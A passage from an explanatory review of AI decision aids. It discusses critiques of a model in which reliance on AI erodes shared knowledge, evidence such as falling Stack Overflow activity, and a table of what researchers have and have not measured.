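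The literary scholar Hollis Robbins objects to the model's assumption that people are all alike and live for one period. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins argues that real societies have older experts who maintain and pass on knowledge for reasons that AI doesn't weaken. Even a few of them would prevent general knowledge from falling to zero. By the same logic as in the extension with AI-made knowledge, though, they would not stop the total from shrinking as other people learned less.

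Kallel and El Louadi think limiting accuracy would be politically unworkable, because no company wants to make its product worse and countries would have to agree on a common limit. They prefer better sharing of knowledge that people have checked. They also cite Socrates' warning that writing would make people forgetful, but accept that AI may be different because it can do the reasoning itself.

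There is some evidence that people now share less. Kallel and El Louadi cite research finding that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company sites, and they may have spent the time they saved on other work that benefits the public. The decline is consistent with the first step of the model, but it provides little evidence about whether people's decisions eventually get worse.

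### What a full assessment needs

No study has measured everything that affects a decision aid's value to society. The table lists the main quantities and the state of the evidence on each.

| Quantity | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| The aid's true accuracy in everyday use | Often measured on past cases, less often in the places that use it |
| The accuracy users believe it has | A few surveys and experiments, mostly with one aid each |
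| How fast that belief rises when the aid improves | Almost nothing, although it determines what developers build |
| Users' accuracy with and without the aid | Hundreds of experiments, but few field studies |
| Checking effort | Time spent, in some studies; rarely what the effort is worth to the user |
| Cost of making the aid more accurate | Little public evidence, since developers keep these figures private |
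| Harm and benefit to other people | A few large trials in medicine, courts and child protection, most too small to detect rare harms |
| How much more people stake on an answer when an aid makes them confident | Sun and colleagues measured the confidence but not its effect on real decisions |
| Loss of skill | Three colonoscopy studies with conflicting results, and short studies of other tasks |
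| How much less people learn and share | Falling activity on public sites, but no estimate of how strongly effort responds to an aid's accuracy |
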